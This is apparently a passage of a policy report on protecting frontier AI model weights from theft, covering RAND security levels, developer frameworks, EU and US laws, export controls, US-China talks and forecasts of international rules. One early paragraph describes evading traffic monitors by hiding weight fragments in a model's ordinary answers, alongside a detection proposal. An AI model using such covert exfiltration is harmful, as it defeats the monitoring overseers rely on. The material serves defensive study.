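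Plutonium can also sit untouched for years, whereas a company earns money from weights only by using them. It loads copies onto many servers, often in several data centers, and each copy needs protection. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to increasingly confine them to data centers.

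The large size of model weights helps the defender, because a company can delay their theft by limiting outgoing traffic from the servers that hold them, much as a barrier delays a thief at a nuclear site. If the weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. At one megabit a second, copying them would take about three months.

An intruder who controls a server might get around a simple traffic monitor by hiding fragments of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would really have produced those answers. The check is meant to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Delay is more useful for protecting weights than for protecting plutonium, because a model loses much of its value once better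 ones appear, while plutonium remains usable in a bomb for thousands of years.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a theft that leaves the original in place could go unnoticed, and a company that did notice might choose not to disclose it.

### RAND's five security levels

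Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from RAND, an American research organization. In their 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a developer and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. They also defined five security levels, each with a preliminary set of measures meant to achieve it.

| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop |
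|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or attacking without a particular target |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

A system at level 5, the highest level, is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations, so it may still fail against a major intelligence agency that makes one company its main target.

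These levels serve some of the purposes of a design basis threat. Because RAND's descriptions are public and the same for everyone, two companies that aim for level 3 are preparing for the same kind of adversary. But RAND has no authority over developers, who can choose a low level or ignore the scale.

Since 2025, researchers have concentrated on the upper levels of the scale. The scheme for checking a model's answers is meant to help a company move from level 3 to level 4 and to lay some groundwork for level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is the first revision of a set of requirements for level 5 in AI data centers. It is called a standard, a term that governments withheld from the IAEA's security documents, but it is a research paper and is not binding. An essay published by IFP, an American think tank, proposes a rapid national effort to reach level 5.

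According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers could make some security improvements fairly quickly if they coordinated, but securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years.

Even perfect protection of the weights would leave other ways to copy a company's work. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the five levels to the methods and know-how that make models better, and lists 44 ways to attack these insights. They are harder to guard than weights, which a company can keep in a few secure places, because an employee can give away a training method in a short conversation. RAND calls this newer framework descriptive rather than prescriptive.

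Competitors can also ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. This practice, called distillation, doesn't require access to the weights. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a congressional proposal to develop guidance for dealing with foreign distillation campaigns.

### What developers state about themselves

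Companies' public statements are hard to compare because some describe the attackers they have prepared for, some describe goals, and some list measures.

Anthropic described its security in unusual detail in May 2025, when it put its "ASL-3" security standard into effect with the release of Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to protect the weights against most attackers, including organized criminals and corporate spies, but not against the most sophisticated insiders or state programs that single out the company. RAND's level 3 is similar, but it covers insider threats without excluding the most sophisticated ones. Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls, including limits on how much data could leave the systems that held the weights and a requirement that two people authorize access to the weights.

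The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use RAND's scale. They recommend about level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These levels reflect the security Google thinks a model needs given what it can do, but they don't show whether a particular data center would pass a test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists the kinds of controls that its more dangerous models require but assigns no RAND level.

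Promises can also be conditional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that would adopt measures based on RAND's report "if and when" it saw evidence that its models were proficient at certain dangerous tasks. The measures would make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers "and eventually" for states. The assessment gave the developer zero on one criterion because none of its security thresholds was quantitative. That may be slightly harsh, since nobody has a good unit for measuring resistance to espionage, but without such thresholds an outsider couldn't tell when the company had kept its promise.

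Other companies have promised less, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had made no public security commitments. Thiergart, who works on the subject, warned before giving her own estimate that the matter was "not publicly stated anywhere".

### Two incidents in October 2026

Two incidents a few weeks apart show how outsiders learn about security at these companies.

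On 9 October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

In the Anthropic case, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its program for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

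Outsiders learned of the first case through an arrest, and of the second because the intruders wanted it known. A spy who succeeded would have had no reason to announce it. In both cases, the public assurance about the weights came from the company itself. These assurances may well be true, but no public body has verified them.

The Cathedral case does not show that Anthropic's weights were easy to steal. A sensible company keeps its payroll and its models on separate systems, so a break-in at one is little evidence about the security of the other. The OpenAI charge, if a court upholds it, would show that an insider was willing to spy on executives. That is a reason to take insiders seriously, but it is not evidence about who could open the weight files.

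Governments may know more than the public about how AI developers guard their weights. But no American regulator has a general duty to inspect those protections the way a nuclear regulator inspects a power plant's defenses.

### What the EU requires

The most direct legal duty is in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, as the newsletter The Framework (2026) notes. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

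"Adequate" leaves as much open as "appropriate" does in the nuclear treaties. A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in some of the detail. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show this in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined.

Under the code, each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its measures are meant to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The signatory then adopts measures from a list or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The Security Goal closely resembles a design basis threat, except that the signatory writes it instead of the state.

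The code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights are already public. This makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free to download. But the exemption also means that the commitment covers fewer models whenever someone publishes a stronger open-weight model.

A company that signs the code also agrees to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the removal of weights, to the Commission's AI Office, generally within five days of learning of them. The public has no right to see these reports.

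The Act applies to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU, so it has more international effect than an ordinary domestic law. Its weak point is that its duties generally begin when a provider puts a model on the European market. They may therefore not cover a model used only inside the company's own laboratories, which could be the one most worth stealing.

### American states

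California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and describe in it how they protect unreleased weights, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. They must also follow the framework they publish. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer that follows a modest plan is in a safer legal position than one that neglects an ambitious plan.

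CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, describes an emerging consensus on making companies write and publish safety frameworks. Nearly all of those rules call for security measures such as protecting weights.

The wording of Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act goes a little further. The act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires covered developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorized access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is not yet binding as of December 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on the same date.

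The state laws are weaker on reporting a theft. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, finds that the definitions of a "critical safety incident" in California and New York require actual harm, such as death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's weights in March and first used them to hurt someone in November, the theft would not count as a critical safety incident under these definitions until November, although a warning would help most in March. A company listed on an American stock exchange may have to disclose the breach earlier under securities rules, but only if it matters to investors.

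Federal law punishes the theft of trade secrets, which can include weights, but has no general rule requiring developers to protect weights from theft.

### The export rule that never took effect

The federal government came close to such a rule in January 2025, when the Biden administration, in its last days, issued an export regulation known as the AI diffusion rule. It would have required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, to much of the world. It also attached security conditions to weights held abroad. The rule did not cover open-weight models.

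Nuclear suppliers use the same method, which needs no new treaty. The United States was in a strong position to impose terms because most advanced AI chips and many leading models came from American companies.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Officials said that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries placed in a second tier. The department objected to the whole system of limits on chips and countries, and dropped the conditions on weights along with the rest. We can infer little from the announcement about whether the administration would have accepted those conditions alone.

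President Trump had already revoked a 2023 executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government how they protected their weights.

One news account, Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026), reports that the Commerce Department returned to export controls in June 2026 by sending Anthropic a letter requiring export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models. That would be a significant change, but the claim needs better confirmation before anyone relies on it. Export licenses also control only deliberate transfers and don't by themselves specify how a company should prevent theft.

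### The bills before Congress

Three major bills on frontier AI were under discussion in Washington at the start of December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and finds that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison does not mention weight security.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the clearest connection to the security of model weights. Its July 2026 version would require large developers to publish and comply with a framework that includes "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The requirement would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would also need a yearly independent audit of whether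 they were following their own frameworks.

That version also treated unauthorized access to weights, or their unauthorized removal, as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce would receive the incident reports and set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Those requirements could have made developers reach a certain level of security instead of only describing their security. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues find no binding federal safety standards in the new version.

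The SAFE AI Act would go further in most respects. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet standards set by the government, which could in principle cover theft. But the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers, and does not mention weights.

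Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A release license alone would do little to prevent theft, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as training ends, perhaps months before the company applies. The regulator would have to require security before then.

Lawmakers have raised the risk in other proposals. An amendment drafted by a House member in June 2026 lists unauthorized "extraction or copying of model weights" among the vulnerabilities it addresses (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). None of these proposals had become law by early December.

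### China's draft controls

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the government adopts a final list, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

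A Chinese company that wanted to install a restricted model in a data center abroad might therefore need permission. The draft shows that Beijing, like Washington in January 2025, sees some models as goods whose movement the state should control. As reported, though, it covers what companies choose to send abroad and does not set a level of protection against burglars or hackers.

### No international duty

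No treaty or other binding international instrument specifically requires states or companies to secure model weights. The nearest texts are voluntary. In a 2023 code of conduct, the G7 countries called on developers to invest in security and suggested that this may include securing weights. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders.

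The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a treaty, but it deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its parties are to promote reliable AI systems through measures that "could include" security requirements, so a government could join without ever asking developers how they store their weights.

Resolution 1540 does not fill the gap, because it concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their means of delivery and related materials. The Security Council wrote its definition of "related materials" in 2004 around treaties and control lists for weapons technology. A general-purpose AI model fits that definition poorly, though a lawyer might argue that it covers a model that could help design a pathogen.

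## Would governments accept binding international rules on securing AI weights?

Governments will probably agree in public that AI developers should protect their most capable models from theft, and they may write more detailed joint advice on how to do it. They are unlikely to accept a binding duty before the end of 2030, and even less likely to allow foreign inspections. This forecast draws on how governments treated nuclear material and on what they have said about AI, most of it in 2026.

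### Which nuclear reasons apply to weights?

Secrecy is the best-supported reason for keeping nuclear security national, and it applies at least as strongly to AI weights. Someone with a list of weak points in an AI company's network can start an attack immediately and remotely, while a thief with a similar list for a plutonium store still has to get there with tools and accomplices. The list for the AI company goes out of date sooner because the company can often fix faulty software within days, but flaws in chips and buildings last for years. Governments could still publish a minimum standard without revealing any company's weaknesses, as RAND did with its five security levels.

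Even talks between governments can reveal sensitive information. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Because this view is public, Chinese officials have a reason to say little in such talks.

A state's control of armed force matters less for weights than for nuclear material, because guards can't stop a thief from copying weights over a network. Its control of personnel files matters more, because frontier developers recruit from all over the world and an employee with legitimate access can do things that outside hackers can't. An international rule on security clearances would help decide which nationalities may work on frontier models, and the US and Chinese governments seem unlikely to leave that decision to an international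 committee. A rule that two people must approve any access to the weights would not raise this problem.

A military exemption would be harder to write for AI weights than it was for plutonium. A navy's uranium is physically separate from a power company's fuel, but armed forces can use the same general-purpose models that companies sell to everyone else. If a treaty exempted military AI, a government could remove its best model from the treaty by classifying it, but defense ministries would fight a treaty without the exemption.

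Differences in threat between countries are a weak reason to keep rules on AI weights non-binding. An insurgency near a reactor is a local problem, but anyone with a network connection can attack an AI developer anywhere. A laboratory in California has to prepare for Chinese intelligence and one in Hangzhou for American intelligence, so both need to defend against a rich and patient state. The main difference is how much harm a stolen model could do, and a standard could account for that by requiring stronger security for the most capable models.

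Many countries fear being excluded from AI in almost the same way they fear being excluded from nuclear technology. At a G20 summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for technology platforms built on open source and not on "exclusive models", according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, had asked at a 2023 summit for AI to be publicly available "on open source terms", the South China Morning Post reported. A country with no frontier developer of its own could reasonably suspect that a security treaty was meant to keep the best models under American control.

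A developer has a much stronger motive to guard an expensive model than a university has to guard an old research reactor. But strict security slows a company's research while its competitors carry on, and most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people who never did business with the company. A common rule would remove this competitive disadvantage for careful companies, provided it also bound their Chinese competitors.

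### What nuclear negotiators did not have to deal with

Private companies own many nuclear power plants, but governments made most of the world's weapons-usable material and worked out how to guard it. AI companies, by contrast, know more about their systems than any ministry does. A treaty would bind states, which would then have to use national law to bind the companies. The United States has no general federal rule on securing weights, so its negotiators would be promising other countries something that Congress has not yet required of US companies.

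Few states host frontier AI developers, which ought to make agreement easier. Most of the leading companies are in the United States and China, so a useful agreement could start with just those two countries, much as smallpox inspections involve only two laboratories. But either country can also block any agreement that matters. Countries without a developer may still have weights to protect, because companies also run copies of their models in data centers abroad.

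A more serious difficulty is that the intelligence services of the states that would sign such rules are among the most capable thieves of AI weights. In nuclear security, states faced a common enemy in terrorists, and the United States did not expect France to steal its plutonium. In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists accusations of AI theft among the obstacles to cooperation.

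The two countries' interests in preventing theft also differ. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis of what states would want from such agreements, assumes that American models stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. On that assumption, the United States has the most to lose from theft, while China might gain more by stealing weights than by helping to prevent theft. China could still sign a general duty to protect weights, because it would apply to China's own companies and would not stop its spies from trying to steal weights abroad.

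Governments could promise not to steal from each other, but the precedent is discouraging. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. American officials later accused China of breaking the promise. The agreement also didn't cover spying for national security, which either government would probably cite to justify stealing a frontier model.

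A treaty on securing AI weights faces a problem that rules on plutonium do not, because some developers publish their weights. The treaty could avoid this by covering only weights that the developer keeps private, as the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act did. It would then protect a lead of some months, because a thief who failed could wait for someone to publish a comparable model. A treaty that also restricted publication would threaten the policy of open release, on which China has built much of its AI diplomacy.

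Security methods also change faster than treaties. If a treaty named particular controls and took as long as the 2005 Amendment to enter into force, those controls would be out of date before it took effect. It would be sensible to state the aim in the treaty and put the technical detail in a document that is easier to change.

### The case against the nuclear comparison

Critics argue, with good reason, that plutonium is a misleading model for weights. Plutonium is scarce, takes huge plants to make and is useful to very few people, whereas weights are files, and millions of people have lawful uses for the models they contain. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open-weight models, on its own, moves the security problem into "less visible and less governable spaces". Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, makes the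 related point that safeguards controlled by the developer do little about models that anyone can run.

Governments also agree about what plutonium does, but not about how dangerous a stolen AI model would be, and that danger changes with each release. A rival can approach a model's abilities by querying it at scale or by hiring the engineers who built it, so perfect protection of the weights might achieve less than perfect protection of plutonium would.

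These objections are strong reasons not to copy nuclear rules into AI law. They would justify a narrow duty that covers only the few most capable unpublished models and ends for each model once it is overtaken. They weaken the comparison less as a guide to diplomacy, because officials negotiating over AI laboratories would be protecting the same secrets and national control as those who refused to report on their guards in 2001. If anything, the critics' case makes a binding agreement less likely, since governments found it hard to agree even about a material whose danger nobody disputed.

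### What governments and developers have said

President Donald Trump publicly rejects international rules on AI. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he vowed to block "globalist regulation" of AI, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026). That position is difficult to reconcile with his officials' talks with China about guardrails, which have been going on since May. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes this contrast.

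Those talks began with a goal close to weight security. During the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*. He did not specify theft, and his words could also cover criminals who open an account. But copying an unpublished model's weights is the most complete way to get hold of it.

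The reasoning behind the protocol is the best argument for an agreement between rivals. A gang that stole an American model could use it against Chinese banks or hospitals, and neither government can deter a gang the way it deters a state. Washington and Beijing might be able to cooperate without trusting each other. Both could require something like level 3 on RAND's scale, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders, while leaving their own spies about as likely to succeed as before. This bargain would be cynical, but it would probably be easier to reach than a promise to stop spying.

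By September the talks had turned to an alert system for AI incidents, which Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan, with chip export controls kept off the agenda (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The Washington summit that followed ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). But the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

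Before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on Bessent's speech. Bessent had also warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, Gonzalez (2026) wrote in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. An administration that thinks this way may want Chinese models kept from terrorists, but it will resist anything that seems likely to slow American companies.

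Congress is divided, and not along party lines. In May, Semafor asked senators about the talks with China. James Lankford, a Republican, wanted "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to dialogue but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Three senators are a tiny sample, but a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate, so a minority who share Blumenthal's view could block one.

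China presents itself as the more willing party. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai calls the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising". But it is easy for Beijing to support coordination while Washington refuses rules, and none of these statements commits China to securing its own laboratories to a particular level.

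The United Kingdom has the most ambitious plan. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The compact's four guardrails cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public benefit, but not securing weights. The closest phrase in the announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that AI should be "kept out of the hands of bad actors". Britain has not yet written the commitments it is seeking into its own law, and it wants international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

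The European Union would have to change the least. Its AI Act already requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models on its market, and a broad international duty would add little to that requirement.

Some developers have asked for much more than any government has offered. In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most capable AI projects. They wanted it to inspect systems, require audits and set conditions on security. The IAEA itself has no such power over the security of nuclear plants. The American government has since preferred a lighter arrangement. It floated the idea of asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks,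 cooperation on cyberattacks*.

### Draft treaties

Researchers have drafted several agreements, most of which aim to limit AI development. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would impose a moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes numerical thresholds but describes them as guesses. It suggests that a real agreement might leave such details out, as the NPT left inspection details to agreements between each state and the IAEA.

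*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which AI projects using more than a certain amount of computing power would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains why weight security also matters to drafts that are mainly about something else. To check how a country uses a model, inspectors would have to monitor every copy, and a stolen copy running in secret would escape their checks. A promising approach is to keep the weights in a few data centers, under security that another party can verify. An agreement to limit AI would therefore need stricter protection of weights than governments are likely to accept for its own sake.

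### A political declaration

The least demanding form of international agreement is a joint statement that developers should protect frontier models from theft. The Nuclear Security Summits set a precedent with their cautious joint statements.

Governments have also favored voluntary texts on AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists the OECD's 2019 principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the G7's 2023 code and only one treaty, the Council of Europe's convention. The 2023 Bletchley Park summit led to a joint commitment by 28 governments and leading companies on testing advanced models before release, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). China attended, but the organizers left it out of a public meeting on safety and security risks.

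Britain and India have called for a compact on AI, and China supports coordination. The main obstacle is Trump's hostility to global regulation, but he does make political commitments. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A sentence on theft in the Manchester Compact would be no harder to accept than that agreement if it named terrorists and criminals as the thieves, created no new body and left each country to decide what to do. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks the British plan needs both the United States and China. This is clearly right for weights, because most leading developers work in those two countries.

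### Shared guidance

INFCIRC/225 is the precedent for shared guidance, and a loose equivalent for AI already exists among allies. In November 2023, the British and American cybersecurity agencies published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from 18 countries, not including China, endorsed. The guidelines advise developers to protect their models but don't specify how capable an attacker to prepare for.

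More specific guidance seems within reach. The British government's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These "standards" are only proposals, however, and nothing in the announcement indicates that they will cover weights.

The United States would like to lead the work. In May, Bessent spoke of using "US best practices, US values" and rolling them out to the world. A document introduced in those terms would have little appeal in Beijing, and G-77 countries would see it as another case of powerful countries writing rules for everyone else. China would find it easier to endorse guidance drafted by experts from many countries and limited to threats from criminals and insiders. But the IAEA takes most of a decade to revise its leading texts by consensus, which is much too slow for AI. A small group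 of countries could publish guidance in a year and revise it often, but the group would have less claim to speak for other countries.

### A broad legal duty

A treaty could require each state to ensure "appropriate" protection for the unpublished weights of the most capable models and leave the choice of measures to national law. Article 2A of the Amendment does roughly this for plutonium. European law already contains a similar duty, and the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act showed that some American legislators were willing to write one.

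No government whose position is described above has proposed such a treaty. The Trump administration, in office until January 2029, would almost certainly oppose one. To be acceptable after that, a treaty would need the reservations that governments demanded for nuclear material: a military exemption, protection for confidential information, and a phrase such as "reasonable and practicable". It would also have to exempt published weights. Congress would probably have to pass a law first, since the Senate is unlikely to accept by treaty a duty that Congress has declined to impose.

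The Security Council could impose the duty faster, without ratification, as it did for physical protection in Resolution 1540, if no permanent member vetoed it. The nuclear case suggests that the permanent members would allow this only after a frightening event, and that the resolution would leave its key terms undefined.

### A detailed common standard

The precedent is the 1998 American draft treaty, which would have set a legal minimum based on INFCIRC/225, but other governments refused this. A similar rule for AI weights might require every developer above some threshold to reach RAND's security level 3 or 4, and specify which controls would meet that level.

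Researchers are writing international standards for securing AI weights, but no government has offered to be bound by one. The United States would object to foreigners setting requirements for its companies. China would suspect that American experts had designed the standard to suit American data centers, and India would ask who could afford to comply.

The most promising model is aviation, where standards are binding but states can give notice of exceptions. However, travelers depend on foreign airports every day, and governments have no comparable experience with AI weights held abroad. They might accept a binding standard if it required only enough security to protect against criminals, and if insurers or large customers already demanded the same controls, so that the treaty added little to what companies were already doing.

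### Outside inspection

The nearest precedent is the IAEA's advisory mission, and allies could plausibly arrange something similar for AI. British experts might review an American laboratory's security at the company's request and give it a confidential report. Mandatory inspections would be harder for rival governments to accept. A Chinese inspector in an American data center would learn how to steal the weights held there, and China would have the same suspicion of an American inspector in Hangzhou.

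Technology might reduce the problem. *AI Security Priorities* describes hardware that would hold the weights and physically restrict access to them. The hardware could support multilateral verification by letting a state prove where its models were and who could use them, in principle without showing an inspector the rest of its defenses. Both sides would first have to trust the hardware, and each would worry that the other had built in a back door.

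Governments might negotiate inspections if they decided to limit AI itself, because they would then need proof that a rival's models stayed where they were supposed to be. They have accepted inspectors for a similar reason under nuclear safeguards. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that states may have more confidence in conditions that worked in earlier agreements. For an agreement to limit AI, the history of safeguards would be a better guide than that of nuclear security, where governments never accepted compulsory outside checks.

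### Chips and cloud services as leverage

Nuclear suppliers gave INFCIRC/225 some of its force by demanding that buyers follow it. The United States could do the same with advanced AI chips, as it briefly planned to in January 2025. It could license sales to a data center abroad only if the owner protected the weights there to an agreed level.

Cloud services would give a supplier more leverage than chip sales. A country that has bought chips can use them for years whatever the seller thinks of its security, much as a reactor keeps running between fuel deliveries. A customer that rents computing power depends on the provider every day, and the provider can inspect its own data centers. American cloud companies could therefore apply a common security standard in dozens of countries without waiting for any of them to sign a treaty.

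This leverage works best on countries that want American technology and have no good alternative, and it works badly on China. According to Asia Times (2026), the consensus in China is that more curbs will only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. Chinese commentators also point to the AI partnerships China formed in July with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South. A government that dislikes American conditions can download Chinese weights and may in time buy Chinese chips. No group that includes China coordinates controls on chip exports as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does for nuclear exports.

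Washington also uses chip export controls for purposes other than security, which makes a deal harder. It tightened restrictions on exports to China just before the Shenzhen summit, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). If restrictions depend on the trade war, a foreign government has no reason to think that protecting weights better will get them lifted. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes a more attractive exchange, in which chipmakers that build in certified safety features would face lighter export controls. It also suggests that regional authorities could certify the use of these chips in developing countries, which might ease the suspicion that Washington was judging its own customers.

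### Forecast to the end of 2030

The percentages below are rough judgments. They assume that no large AI disaster happens first.

| Form | What would have to happen by the end of 2030 | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | The United States, China and at least ten other governments call for frontier models to be protected from theft | 60% |
| Shared guidance | The United States and at least five other governments publish guidance on securing frontier weights that names the attackers to prepare for | 60% |
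| Shared guidance with China | China endorses the same guidance | 15% |
| Broad legal duty | A treaty or Security Council resolution in force obliges both the United States and China to protect weights | 7% |
| Detailed common standard | Both countries are legally bound to the same specific level of protection | 2% |
| Outside inspection | Foreign inspectors may check weight security in both countries without a fresh invitation | 2% |

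Governments are far more likely to accept guidance than binding law. A declaration or guide can be issued within months, and a government can later abandon it with little consequence. A treaty has to overcome opposition from an American administration that rejects global rules, pass the Senate, and complete the slow process of ratification, all within four years.

A crisis could do more than argument to make governments willing to accept binding rules. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that an AI crisis could bring significant international change if decision-makers have prepared for it, and recommends drafting treaty frameworks in advance so that governments can deploy them quickly. Chernobyl and the attacks of September 2001 led to significant changes in nuclear law.

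Who stole the model would matter as much as the damage. If a criminal group stole a frontier model and used it to shut down hospitals in several countries, the United States and China would have a common enemy and visible victims, and the chance of a broad legal duty to secure weights within two years might rise to a third or more. If American officials showed that Chinese intelligence had taken the same model, the more likely results would be sanctions, tighter chip controls and an end to the talks. If nobody could attribute the theft, both reactions might happen at once.

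Less dramatic developments would also justify a higher estimate. If the United States passed a federal law setting a minimum level of weight security, its negotiators could offer other countries a rule that American companies already followed. If leading Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, China would have more secrets to lose and more reason to want everyone's laboratories secure against criminals. Proven hardware for checking where weights are kept would also help, mainly with inspection. The estimates would fall if open-weight models caught up with the best private models, since little would be left worth guarding.

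The first evidence should come soon. If the standards the AI Security Institute publishes before the Miami meeting cover how developers store their weights, and American and Chinese officials agree to discuss that part, the chance of joint guidance with China would look considerably higher than 15 percent.
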